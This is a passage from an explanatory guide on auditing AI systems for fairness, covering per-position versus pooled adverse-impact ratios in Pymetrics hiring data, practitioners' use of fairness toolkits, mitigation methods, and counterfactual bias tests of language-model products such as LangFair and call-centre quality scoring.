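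The shares of applications and applicants are easy to confuse. A person who sent one of five applications to an adverse position counts fully towards the share of applicants, but only that application counts towards the share of applications. Neither figure is a rejection rate, because the models still recommended many people for these positions. The last row is a better guide to the number of recommendations lost, which for Black applicants is about 7% of all their applications.

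Grouping positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in some individual positions. In management jobs, for example, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet 5 of the 34 positions tested showed adverse impact. The combined figures fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for both Black and Asian applicants.

Combining race and sex produced higher figures. Of the applications from Black women, 44% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase may come from the method, because dividing people into more groups can raise the highest selection rate, which is the rate every other group is compared with.

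The company's own researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion. They analysed 60 job models used on about 400,000 candidates in 2019 and 2020, and reported an average Black–white impact ratio of 0.93. Bommasani and colleagues object that the company reported only aggregate results. Some jobs could still have fallen below 0.8, especially as the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10.

Pymetrics had also tried to prevent adverse impact when it trained its models. In a study that Pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that training included this constraint. Some positions still failed, possibly because the applicants differed from the people in the company's pre-launch tests. If so, even tests tailored to a particular job did not fully predict the results for that job's real applicants.

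Under its agreement with the researchers, Pymetrics had 30 days to review the paper and could have confidential information removed. The company could also ask the researchers to document any steps it took in response to negative findings. The paper describes no such steps and includes no reply from Pymetrics.

### Chance flags and the limits of the data

A position with few applicants can have an impact ratio below 0.8 by chance. If a model recommends 60% of people in both groups in the long run, and 20 people from each group apply, group A's impact ratio will be below 0.8 about one time in five. The significance test removes most of these false alarms, but a researcher who runs hundreds of tests will still get some. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter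 standard designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of all significant results. The correction reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

They report both figures because a regulator might investigate a single employer without making that correction. The stricter figure is the safer estimate of how widespread the problem was, but it probably misses some small positions with real disparities.

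The pooled comparison is also worth keeping, because a small gap that occurs in every job may be hard to detect within any one job but clear when all the jobs are combined. The pooled gap between white and Black applicants, 5.8 percentage points, passes the four-fifths rule but is far too large to be chance in a dataset of this size.

The data have other limits. They come from one vendor, Pymetrics, whose games differ from résumé screening, so the results may not describe other hiring software. Another company acquired Pymetrics in 2022, so the results may not describe current products either. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the researchers think they underestimated the number of adverse positions and affected people. That is likely, but people who report their race may also differ from those who don't. Many applicants were outside the United States (London was the most common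 city in the data), and for them the US standard measures disparity but may have no legal force.

The researchers also had no independent evidence of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. They can't say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, or whom the employers eventually hired. This missing information doesn't change the selection rates, but it limits what anyone can conclude about their causes.

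### One applicant and many employers

Pooled and per-job comparisons are both between groups. Bommasani and colleagues also followed individuals who applied to several positions. Of the people who applied to four, 10% were not recommended for any. If the decisions had been independent and each had carried the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. In their own calculation, the researchers allowed for the different rejection rates of different positions and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

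They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Reuse of game results and models probably explains the difference. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application, so one poor performance could affect every application the person made in that period. Some employers also shared a model.

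The data cannot rule out that some of these people were unsuited to all the jobs they applied for. But when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so nobody was unsuitable everywhere. Comparing results by race or sex may not detect this harm, because the people rejected everywhere may not share a protected attribute. A vendor that serves many employers can check for it by linking each person's results across employers, but a single employer can't.

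### What New York City asks auditors to calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires the yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools mentioned earlier. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios from records of past selections. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance allows a vendor to give the auditor data from multiple employers, and the city's example calculation appears to pool all of it. The guidance does not address the difference between pooled and per-position ratios.

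A vendor with results like those of Pymetrics could therefore report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and leave out the 82 positions with adverse impact. An employer that relied on the audit would not learn whether its own job was one of them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately. Until the guidance changes, an employer can ask its vendor for the figures for its own jobs and the number of applicants in each group.

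A more basic weakness of the law is that employers have discretion over whether it covers their software, and researchers have found that this limits its effect. A better calculation would not help applicants to an employer that has decided it doesn't need an audit.

### Choosing the unit for another product

Combined results can also hide differences when one company supplies several sites or customers. A triage model might miss patients who need an interpreter more often than other patients at one hospital and less often at another, so that the combined figures look equal. Each hospital should therefore have its own results. A lender that uses one model for mortgages and another for credit cards should test them separately.

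The team should usually start with the smallest unit that has its own model, cut-off score or staff making the final decision. If that unit has too few people for a clear result, the team can combine several months of data before it combines different sites or jobs. It should also report the pooled result across sites or jobs alongside the separate ones, since pooling may reveal a small gap common to all of them.

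To make the choice explicit, Truong and colleagues recommend a template from earlier work on measurement. The team states what amount of what concept it will measure, in which outputs and for which population. For a warehouse job, an employer might write: "We will measure the ratio of recommendation rates between racial groups, in the model's first-round recommendations, for everyone who applies to this warehouse this year." This statement makes clear that the test covers only this warehouse and does not measure who is finally hired.

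## Running a fairness toolkit on a real product

Once a team has decided which groups to compare and on what measure, a toolkit can calculate the gap between them in a few lines of code. Most of the mistakes researchers have recorded happen before or after that calculation, when people prepare the data, copy an example or decide what to do about the result.

Suppose a company sells schools a model that flags pupils who need extra tutoring, and suspects that it works less well for pupils who speak another language at home. With invented numbers, a full run would go like this:

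1. **Data.** The team takes the records of 2,000 pupils whom it did not use to train the model. For each pupil, it needs the model's prediction and whether the pupil turned out to need tutoring.
2. **Groups.** It adds a column for home language. The school's language is the home language of 1,500 pupils, and 500 speak another.
3. **Measure.** The worst error here is to miss a pupil who needs help, so the team compares false negative rates, or miss rates.
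4. **Gap.** The model missed 60 of the 300 pupils who needed tutoring in the larger group (20%) and 60 of the 150 in the smaller group (40%). The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 29.
5. **Mitigation.** The team lowers the cut-off score for the smaller group.
6. **Re-test.** On the records of 2,000 other pupils with the same mix of groups and needs, the model now misses 33 of 150 in the smaller group (22%). But among that group's pupils who don't need tutoring, the share it flags has risen from 10% to 24%.
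7. **Report.** The team explains the gap, the fix and its cost to whoever decides on the product. The cost is 76 more flagged pupils, so schools must either pay for more tutoring or take places from others.

### Preparing the data and the groups

In 2022, Deng and colleagues watched practitioners attempt a similar task. They recruited people who had run into fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Each participant first built a model to predict which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed tutoring, using records from about 650 students. In an hour-long interview, the participant then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one and tried to apply it while thinking aloud. Of the 41 people who volunteered, 11 finished. The researchers also ran an online survey, with between 21 and 56 people answering each question.

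Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive trait. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring columns such as sex or address, and none of the seven considered whether the remaining columns might act as proxies for them. A tutoring model that never receives a pupil's home language can still infer it from the pupil's neighbourhood or reading scores. If the team deletes the home language column, it also can't calculate the gap between groups. The team can keep a trait for testing while leaving it out of the model's inputs.

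Participants used their own experience to choose groups. A former teacher worried about the columns on parents' jobs, because teachers may judge a child by the parents' education. This was a useful idea, but the team would have missed it without a member who had taught. Several participants wanted to consult experts on education or law before they built anything.

Other participants changed their prediction task to suit the toolkit. Seven had set out to predict a number, and five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. Only two participants objected to choosing the task on this basis. The switch would do little harm if a school either offers a pupil tutoring or doesn't. But if the school gives more hours to pupils who are further behind, a yes-or-no label leaves out how far behind each pupil is. A team in that position can keep predicting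 a number and compare the average size and direction of the model's errors in each group, which Fairlearn now supports.

### Choosing a measure and reading the gap

Most of Deng's participants started coding by pasting examples straight from the toolkits' tutorials. Only one tried to work out what a particular measure or choice of groups would imply. Copying an example rarely matters when drawing a chart, but in a fairness test it may bring in the example author's measure, groups and threshold, such as the 80% threshold in AI Fairness 360's tutorial on medical spending.

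The short interview may have encouraged participants to rush, but they said they would do the same at work, and 14 of 24 survey respondents agreed they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. A simple safeguard is to delete the groups, measure and threshold from any copied code and fill them in from the team's written plan.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in spring 2022 for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023). Twenty of them had used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 before. The researchers asked each practitioner to investigate whether a hospital could predict which patients would return within 30 days. Twelve of the 30 used the toolkit uncritically. They ran all its measures, then judged the model by ones they had often picked arbitrarily.

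Participants with less experience were more likely to do this. Six of the ten newcomers did, compared with four of the nine with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. All ten participants who had often discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines judged their choices by the use case. Such discussions may teach people to be careful, although careful people may also be more likely to seek them out.

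In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 GitHub projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. They classed 60 as attempts at a real-world task, such as approving credit or predicting which patients will stay in care. Fifty of the 60 used general-purpose counts and rates, such as the number of false positives, while only about ten used a ready-made measure of the gap between groups. None used a measure designed for subgroups, such as Black women.

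The figures suggest that most of the specialised measures in these libraries go unused. Some of the 50 projects may still have compared groups, since a developer can calculate a false positive rate for each group and subtract. The researchers identified measures by matching function names, so they would also have missed a developer who combined race and sex into one column and then used an ordinary measure.

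Das and colleagues also sorted 4,212 posts from the libraries' discussion pages by topic. About a third concerned datasets, and a fifth asked for opinions, for instance on how to approach a problem. Only about 1% concerned troubleshooting, but this excludes installation problems, which were a separate topic. The libraries' developers wrote some of the posts, so the posts are an imperfect guide to users' difficulties. Still, better software alone would not answer many of these questions.

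### Whether a published fix carries over

Toolkits include mitigation methods that researchers have tested on public datasets, and a product team needs to know whether these methods would also work on its own data. Some of the best evidence comes from *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight traditional methods on three datasets, to predict who earns more than $50,000, who will reoffend and who will default on a payment. Each dataset had two protected attributes, which made six tasks. The researchers trained four kinds of model for each task and averaged the results over three random splits of the data.

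Eight methods were tested on six tasks using three measures: the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates (100% minus the false negative rate), and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Five of the methods reduced all three measures on every task, though sometimes only slightly. A published fix can therefore carry over from one dataset to another, at least when both are public and the task is a yes-or-no prediction from tabular data.

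Each of the other three methods widened at least one gap. One was adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's outputs, and the first model is trained to make this harder. On the income data, it cut the gap in selection rates between men and women from 18.1 to 4.8 points, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 9.6 to 21.8 points. On the reoffending data, it widened the gap in selection rates between men and women from 28.4 to 34.8 points. A team that had read only about the first result could choose this method and make its own product less fair.

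Developers don't seem to have settled on a standard fix even within one field. Das and colleagues found that some credit-approval projects altered the training data, while others constrained the training or adjusted the finished model's output.

A fix that works statistically may still be unacceptable. In the tutoring example, the team set a separate cut-off for pupils who speak another language at home. Balayn and colleagues note that separate cut-offs can amount to direct discrimination, because they treat people differently based on their group. One of their participants thought a company could not publicly admit to changing a model's outputs this way. The team should consult a lawyer before building such a fix.

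Li and colleagues compared the traditional methods with eight that use language models. For these eight, the researchers turn each person's record into text, add 16 examples with known outcomes and ask the model for a prediction. The methods differ mainly in how they choose or label the examples, and one takes half from each group.

The traditional methods did better than language-model methods running on GPT-4o-mini. Their average gap was 48.3% smaller for selection rates, 59.6% smaller for true positive rates and 51.6% smaller for the combined measure, and their accuracy was 11.1% higher. The advantage was statistically significant in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 predictive performance comparisons.

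The researchers repeated the test on the income data with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and the traditional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. They also fine-tuned two smaller language models, training them further on the full training data, which brought the language models' results much closer to those of the traditional methods. But the fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer than the traditional methods in any comparison, and fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took an average of 1.1 hours for each task and method. Companies have released stronger models since, so the ranking could change. For now, a team with an ordinary table of data has little reason to replace a traditional method with a language model to improve fairness.

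### Testing the fix on the right people

Earlier studies of the language-model methods had reported better results, and Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to the test data. Those studies had typically used artificially balanced samples, with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. Li and colleagues ran the same methods on 512 people from the income data, first with a balanced sample and then with a random one that kept the natural mix, and repeated each test three times.

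This table gives the average gaps for the eight methods, in percentage points.

| Gap between groups | Sex: balanced | Sex: natural | Race: balanced | Race: natural | Overall rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 6.5 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 10.6 | 138.4% |
| True positive rate | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 16.2 | 49.7% |
| Average of true and false positive rate gaps | 7.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 10.7 | 36.2% |

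The gap in selection rates more than doubled on the natural sample. Arithmetic probably accounts for much of this, as the earlier screening example shows. That tool has equal error rates for both groups, but it selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B because a smaller share of B's applicants are qualified. If the tool were tested on 50 qualified and 50 unqualified people from each group, it would select 45% of both, and the test would miss the 21-point gap among real applicants.

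Balancing should not affect error-rate measures in this way, because they compare only people with the same true outcome. The two measures hardly changed for sex but rose for race, and chance may explain part of that rise. The researchers recorded the size of each gap and ignored its direction, so random differences do not cancel out when the gaps are averaged. A balanced sample of 512 has 128 people for each combination of group and outcome, whereas a natural one may include very few high earners from the smaller group. If a method truly finds 80% of high earners in both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points with 128 high earners in each group, and about 10 points with 12 in one group and 110 in the other.

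Li and colleagues advise caution about any result from a balanced test. Their caution is right for selection rates and precision, which a team should measure on a sample with the same proportions of each group as the population where the product will be used. For error rates, a balanced sample can be better because it includes enough people from small groups.

After trying to reduce bias, the team must also test the retrained model's predictions for people who were not in the training data. Das and colleagues describe a project in which a developer looked for ethnic bias in data on the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police. The developer applied reweighing, which gives some records more weight so that group and outcome are no longer related in the training data, and then recalculated the gap between groups in the reweighted data. Reweighing is designed to remove that gap, so the check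 would pass however the retrained model behaved.

The same project also measured how far the ratio of selection rates was from 0.5, instead of from 1, which is the ratio when the rates are equal. A model that selected one group half as often as the other would therefore have scored zero, the best possible score. The developer could have caught the error by running the code on a small example with a known answer.

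### Reporting to the people who decide

The person who runs the toolkit often can't act on the result. Participants in Balayn's study said they could make harms visible, but that whoever had requested the model had the final say on using it. Demand from stakeholders also affects whether anyone tests for fairness at all. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, 22 of 24 respondents said it was important in that decision.

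In an early study, *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) asked 20 practitioners to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario with the help of fairness toolkits. According to Deng and colleagues, the participants only had to interpret results that the researchers had prepared in advance. These results strongly influenced their decisions, but the researchers concluded that toolkits presented them poorly, and drew up a rubric for judging toolkits. People may therefore act on a toolkit's chart even when it is confusing.

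Deng's participants liked a Fairlearn dashboard that displayed results as charts, partly because they could show it to managers. Fairlearn's developers have since stopped working on it, and a dashboard would leave out most of what a manager needs anyway. For the tutoring model, three sentences would be more useful: "Among pupils who need tutoring, the model misses 40% of those who speak another language at home and 20% of the others. A lower cut-off reduces the 40% to 22% but flags 76 more pupils in every 2,000. We need a decision on who will pay for their tutoring." The numbers of pupils and the interval can follow for anyone who wants to check.

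### When the standard run does not fit

Some products, such as recommender systems, have no obvious outcome column or short list of groups. These systems choose the products, videos or job advertisements that each person sees. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2022 interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who built such systems at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year.

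A recommender system affects the people who receive recommendations and the people who want their products or posts recommended. Showing little-known sellers more often may be fairer to them but give buyers suggestions they like less. Participants found it hard to decide whose interests should come first, and one wanted a standard procedure for such decisions. Yan and colleagues cite recent research in which balancing several aims did not always leave some users worse off, so a team should check whether a conflict exists before sacrificing anyone's interests.

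Practitioners have to divide their time even between aims that don't conflict. One participant had to consider equal treatment of job seekers in one region while also making sure advertisers in several regions followed different rules. No participant spent more than 10% of their time on fairness.

The number of groups was another obstacle. Two participants said they had thousands to consider, often with too little data on each. With 3,000 groups and a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a team would expect about 150 false alarms even if the system treated every group alike. The team would have to choose a few comparisons in advance, based on who could be harmed most.

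Old records are also less useful for testing a recommender system than for testing the tutoring model. They show how people responded to what the old system recommended, but a new system will recommend different things. Participants therefore found some problems only after launch. In a typical project, they started with measures from earlier projects and wrote more than five new ones. About half had trouble reusing colleagues' older measures because nobody had recorded their purpose.

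Participants were wary of using published mitigation methods on a live system. One said there was "unknown risk" and that a large drop in performance would be a disaster. This fear is reasonable, because adversarial training performed very differently across datasets. A team could limit the risk by trying the fix on a small share of users and preparing a quick way to reverse it.

The companies' fairness teams typically joined only after a model was in online testing, when changes were harder to make. Participants found the legal teams easier to work with because those teams were involved from the start and gave clear answers. But the researchers interviewed no one from the legal or fairness teams, who might describe these relationships differently. Company practice may have changed since 2022. The technical difficulties are likely to last longer because they come from how recommender systems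 work.

### Whether toolkits change products

A toolkit can be easy to use and still make no difference to the people a product affects. Berman and colleagues found that most evaluations of responsible-AI tools have examined usability. To find out whether the tools have any effect, they draw on evaluation methods from other fields and propose steps that involve both developers and affected communities.

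Balayn and colleagues came closer than most researchers to measuring a toolkit's effect. Their ten newcomers worked on the hospital task, took a tutorial on one toolkit and then worked on a second task for an insurance company, predicting how heavily people would use medical services. Before the tutorial, they did not readily consider fairness. Afterwards, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, compared fairness measures and considered fixes. But they paid no more attention than before to harms outside the model's outputs, such as those arising from the system's purpose.

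The tutorial may not be the only reason for the improvement. By the second task, each newcomer had also spent a long time answering a researcher's questions about harm, and one said that this discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. No comparison group had the same discussion without the tutorial. The tasks were also exercises, so they didn't change decisions about any patients or customers.

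The GitHub projects are a weak guide to real products too. Das and colleagues classed 71% of the 204 projects as learning or exploration, such as tutorials. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers excluded real-world projects with only one contributor and had no access to companies' private code. Researchers also can't tell from published code whether anyone changed a decision because of a test.

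A company could collect better evidence by introducing a toolkit to its product teams at different times. It would measure the same gaps among real users of every product, before and after each team started using the toolkit, and record any change a team made because of a test. If gaps shrank soon after each team started, but not in products whose teams hadn't started yet, the toolkit was probably part of the reason. For the tutoring model, the company would measure how many pupils who needed help in each language group received it.

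## Testing a product built on a language model

The tutoring model in the previous section gives yes-or-no answers, which a toolkit can count, but a chatbot or summarising tool writes text. Many teams building such products will start from a score the model's developer has already published on a benchmark, which is a fixed test set and scoring rule. Google and Anthropic, for instance, have tested models on the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ. Its questions are about people from different groups and often don't give enough information for a definite answer. A model scores badly if its answers lean towards a stereotype.

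BBQ asks questions such as whether a boy or a girl is better at maths, which few customers would ask a product. A good BBQ score is useful to a product team only if bias on such questions correlates with bias in the tasks the product performs.

### Abstract tests and everyday tasks

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked this for one kind of bias, the association of jobs with men or women. They used 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women, and tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

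The researchers began with two abstract tasks of the kind benchmarks use. In one, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" has too many clients, and the model must identify who the pronoun refers to. In the other, the model continues a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compare how likely male and female words are to come next. They then had the same models do three more realistic tasks, writing user personas (short sketches of imaginary customers that designers use), simple paragraphs for people learning English, and bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have each occupation. Each Llama 2 model generated 30 texts per occupation for each of these three tasks, and the researchers classed a text as male or female by its pronouns.

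They scored every task with the same three measures, all of which average a gap over the occupations:

- Skew is the male share minus the female share. It shows whether men dominate overall.
- Neutrality is the size of that gap, ignoring its direction. If every engineer is male and every nurse female, the two cancel out in the skew, but neutrality is as bad as it can be.
- Stereotype is the share that fits the usual stereotype for the job minus the share that goes against it. In the abstract version, the researchers compared how well the model understood stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

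Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13B model (13 billion parameters) was the least biased on all three abstract tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures on each of three tasks), neutrality in the language exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average.

The abstract tests identified the best model in two of the nine comparisons, close to the three expected by chance. This suggests that the tests are of little help, but not that they are misleading. If they identified the best model 60% of the time, they would get two or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time. That calculation treats the nine comparisons as independent, but they all concern the same three models, so the evidence is weaker than the figure implies. Lum and colleagues describe the Flan-PaLM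 results as similar.

The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results. A team making a story app could not have relied on the results from the persona task, even though both tasks involve writing about an invented person, so replacing BBQ with a more lifelike benchmark might not solve the problem.

Lum and colleagues wrote the realistic prompts themselves because little data on real use was public. They considered only two genders, and developers have since replaced the models they tested several times. The study is best read as an early warning that a general score may not carry over to real use, rather than an estimate of how often this happens with current models.

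### Testing with the product's own prompts

Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, proposes testing a use case, meaning a model together with the kinds of prompts it will receive. LangFair, a free Python library from the US healthcare company CVS Health, puts this into practice. A company with a tool that summarises customers' complaints could use it like this:

1. The team draws a representative sample of complaints and adds the instructions that its product sends with each one.
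2. LangFair sends every prompt to the model several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.
3. The library searches the prompts for words that refer to a protected attribute, such as "she" or "father". Where it finds them, it makes counterfactual pairs by swapping the words, so that one version of a complaint comes from a man and the other from a woman.
4. The team chooses measures that suit the product's task.
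5. LangFair scores the responses.

| Task | Example | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | Summarising complaints | Share of toxic responses; share of stereotyped responses; similarity of the two responses in a pair |
| Sorting people or cases | Screening applicants | Selection rates or error rates for each group, chosen much as in the Aequitas tree |
| Recommending | Suggesting courses to a student | Overlap between the two lists in a pair |

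The toxic share is the fraction of responses that a separate classifier scores at 0.5 or more. The simplest overlap measure for recommendations is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If a model suggests five courses to a man and five to a woman, and three are the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

One of LangFair's measures of text similarity finds the longest sequence of words that two responses share in the same order. Suppose one response is "then he drove his car to work" and the other is identical except that it uses "she" and "her". They share five of their seven words, a similarity of 0.71, although only the gendered words differ, as expected. The team should therefore mask those words before comparing the responses, which raises the score to 1. Another measure compares the meanings of the two texts, using numbers that a separate model assigns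 to each.

High similarity is not always desirable. Bouchard contrasts career guidance, which should not depend on a student's gender, with medical guidance, where men and women may need different screening tests. The team has to decide which differences are legitimate before it runs the comparison, as Truong and colleagues recommend for any measure of unfairness.

LangFair's word swapping works well for "he" and "she", but age and disability have no short list of words to swap. The library handles single responses, not whole conversations, and leaves the team to decide what score counts as a pass. Its toxicity and stereotype scores come from classifiers that have their own biases. Bouchard notes that toxicity classifiers have given more false alarms on text that mentions minority groups, which is the text that matters most in a fairness test. The team should read a sample of their own product's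 responses before trusting these scores.

### Whether prompts matter more than models

Bouchard tried the method on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro versions of Gemini 2.5. Each model produced about 25,000 responses to each of five prompt sets. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models, then compares two of them on stereotyping.

| Prompt set | Toxic responses | Stereotyped responses | Stereotyped: GPT-4o | Stereotyped: GPT-4o-mini |
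|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished text likely to provoke toxicity | 18.1–64.5% | 8.2–16.2% | 8.2% | 10.2% |
| Mild unfinished text | 0.2–1.7% | 2.8–5.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Conversations to summarise | 0–0.2% | 5.6–8.9% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Opinions about men or women, to agree or disagree with | 0.4–1.3% | 10.7–28.4% | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Open-ended sentences about men or women | 0% | 2.5–7.7% | 7.7% | 2.5% |

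GPT-4o gave toxic responses 18.1% of the time on the provoking prompts and 0.3% of the time on the mild ones. A team choosing a model to summarise conversations would learn little from the first figure, since GPT-4o's rate of toxic responses on that task rounded to zero. Which model produced fewer stereotyped responses also depended on the prompts. GPT-4o produced about half as many as GPT-4o-mini when it had to agree or disagree with opinions, but three times as many when it completed open-ended sentences.

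Bouchard goes too far in concluding from results like these that a single model's results vary more across prompt sets than different models' results do on any one set. On the provoking prompts, the models' toxic shares ranged from 0.181 to 0.645, a spread of 46 percentage points. Four of the five models varied less than that across all the prompt sets. The claim also fails for two models on stereotyping, though it holds for similarity in meaning.

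On average, the toxic share varies more with the prompts than with the model. It ranges from 0% to 36% across the five prompt sets when averaged over the five models, but only from 4% to 13% across the models when averaged over the prompt sets. This difference partly reflects the design, because the first set contains prompts that its makers had labelled as likely to produce toxic text.

Model and prompts also interact, so a team needs to know how often each kind of prompt will occur. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave toxic responses to 64.5% of the provoking prompts and 0.5% of the mild ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them to 33.5% and 1.7%. If 1% of a product's prompts are provoking and the rest are mild, the overall toxic shares are

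Flash-Lite: 0.01 × 64.5% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 1.1%

Pro: 0.01 × 33.5% + 0.99 × 1.7% = 2.0%

If 10% of prompts are provoking, the shares are 6.9% and 4.9%, and Pro becomes the better choice. The order changes when provoking prompts make up about 3.7% of the total.

A large number of responses can give false confidence in such figures. The open-ended set has only 78 prompt pairs, with 320 responses for each, and responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent responses is

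total responses ÷ [1 + (responses per prompt − 1) × correlation]

If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of, for example, 0.1, then 78 prompts with 320 responses each give about as much information as 760 independent responses. A thousand prompts with 25 responses each give about as much as 7,400, with almost the same amount of computing. Teams should usually add more prompts rather than collect more responses to each one.

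All five prompt sets come from academic work or imitate it. Bouchard chose them so that others could repeat the experiment, and expects real products to differ from one another in a similar way. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that results from one academic set may not hold for another.

To separate bias from ordinary variation, a team also has to measure the similarity between repeated responses to the same prompt. On the open-ended sentences, the two responses in a pair had an average similarity in meaning of 0.51 to 0.57, against about 0.90 for summaries. Bouchard interprets the low figure as evidence that the models treat men and women differently, but a model that completes "The man worked as a..." twice may well choose two different jobs.

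### A test built for call centres

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) include a comparison of this kind in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. They work at Observe.AI, which makes call-centre software, and they tested language models on a job that managers used to do. The model reads the transcript of a call, answers yes-or-no questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer, and writes coaching notes. Its scores can affect an agent's pay and promotion.

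The researchers tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts from 12 fields, including healthcare and finance, using 30 questions. They changed one feature of a transcript at a time, such as the agent's name, or added a header with information about the agent or customer. A language model checked that each edited transcript kept its original meaning, and people then audited the results. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of transcripts in which the yes-or-no answer changes. They also ran the unedited transcripts more than once to measure how often answers change without any edit.

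| What changed in the transcript | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat run) | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name suggesting another religion | 6.3% |
| Name and pronouns suggesting another gender | 6.8% |
| Formality of the agent's language | 7.1% |
| Agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Name and phrases suggesting another religion | 9.2% |
| Information about the customer | 9.6% |
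| Name and language suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Earlier coaching notes about the agent | 16.4% |

The models' average flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and its answers changed in 1.3% of repeat runs.

Cues in an agent's speech, such as a few words of Spanish or "Inshallah", had more effect than a name alone, so a test that only swapped names and pronouns would have missed the largest effects. Any test that treats a prompt as low-risk because it contains no word for a protected group has the same problem. Coaching notes are not a protected attribute, but they could pass on earlier unfairness. If a supervisor wrongly noted that an agent lacked empathy, the model might mark down the agent's next call. A team that knows how call centres work would think to test such notes, which there is no reason to include in a general bias benchmark.

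The flip rate doesn't show which group the changes favour. Suppose 68 answers in 1,000 pairs change when the agent's gender changes. If 34 changes favour women and 34 favour men, both groups have the same pass rate, although some individuals still get a different result because of their name. If 50 favour men and 18 favour women, men's pass rate is 3.2 percentage points higher. Teams should report both the flip rate and the difference in pass rates.

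Some of the flips may also come from the act of editing the text, regardless of what the edit suggests about the agent. The flip rate for gender was slightly below the rate for formality, so it would help to test new names that suggest the same gender and ethnicity as the old ones. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar placebo test on multiple-choice questions. They added "Black", "White" or the irrelevant word "standing" to the description of a person. Averaged over five models, F1 (a combined accuracy score from 0 to 1) rose by 0.10 with "Black" and 0.02 with "White", and fell by 0.01 with "standing". On average, adding "Black" therefore had a larger effect than adding an irrelevant word, although the two effects were almost the same in two of the five models.

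The call-centre study also gives a reason not to choose a model by accuracy alone. GPT-4o answered 83% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini, on a low reasoning setting, answered 81%, but GPT-5-mini had the lower flip rate, 6.3% against 8.5%. Telling the models to be fair produced only modest improvements. The study shows how unfair scores could arise, but it does not measure the harm they have done, because Mayilvaghanan and colleagues did not track agents' pay or promotions.

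### Unstable scores and steadier behaviour

A model's score on a general benchmark can also depend on how the tester lays out the questions. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, put the same questions to 13 models in 22 formats. They listed the possible answers in 11 ways, including with letters, with numbers and not at all, and asked the model to give its reasons either before or after its answer. They ran each format five times on two benchmarks, BBQ and Difference-Awareness. Difference-Awareness tests whether a model recognises when groups need different treatment.

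For each model and category of question, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in the score came from the format. The medians were 55% and 61% for BBQ's two scores and 90% and 85% for Difference-Awareness's two. The total variation here includes only variation between formats and between repeat runs, so a high percentage means that format mattered more than chance, not that it mattered more than the choice of model. Even if format had no effect, random variation between 22 formats with five runs each would produce a figure of about 19%.

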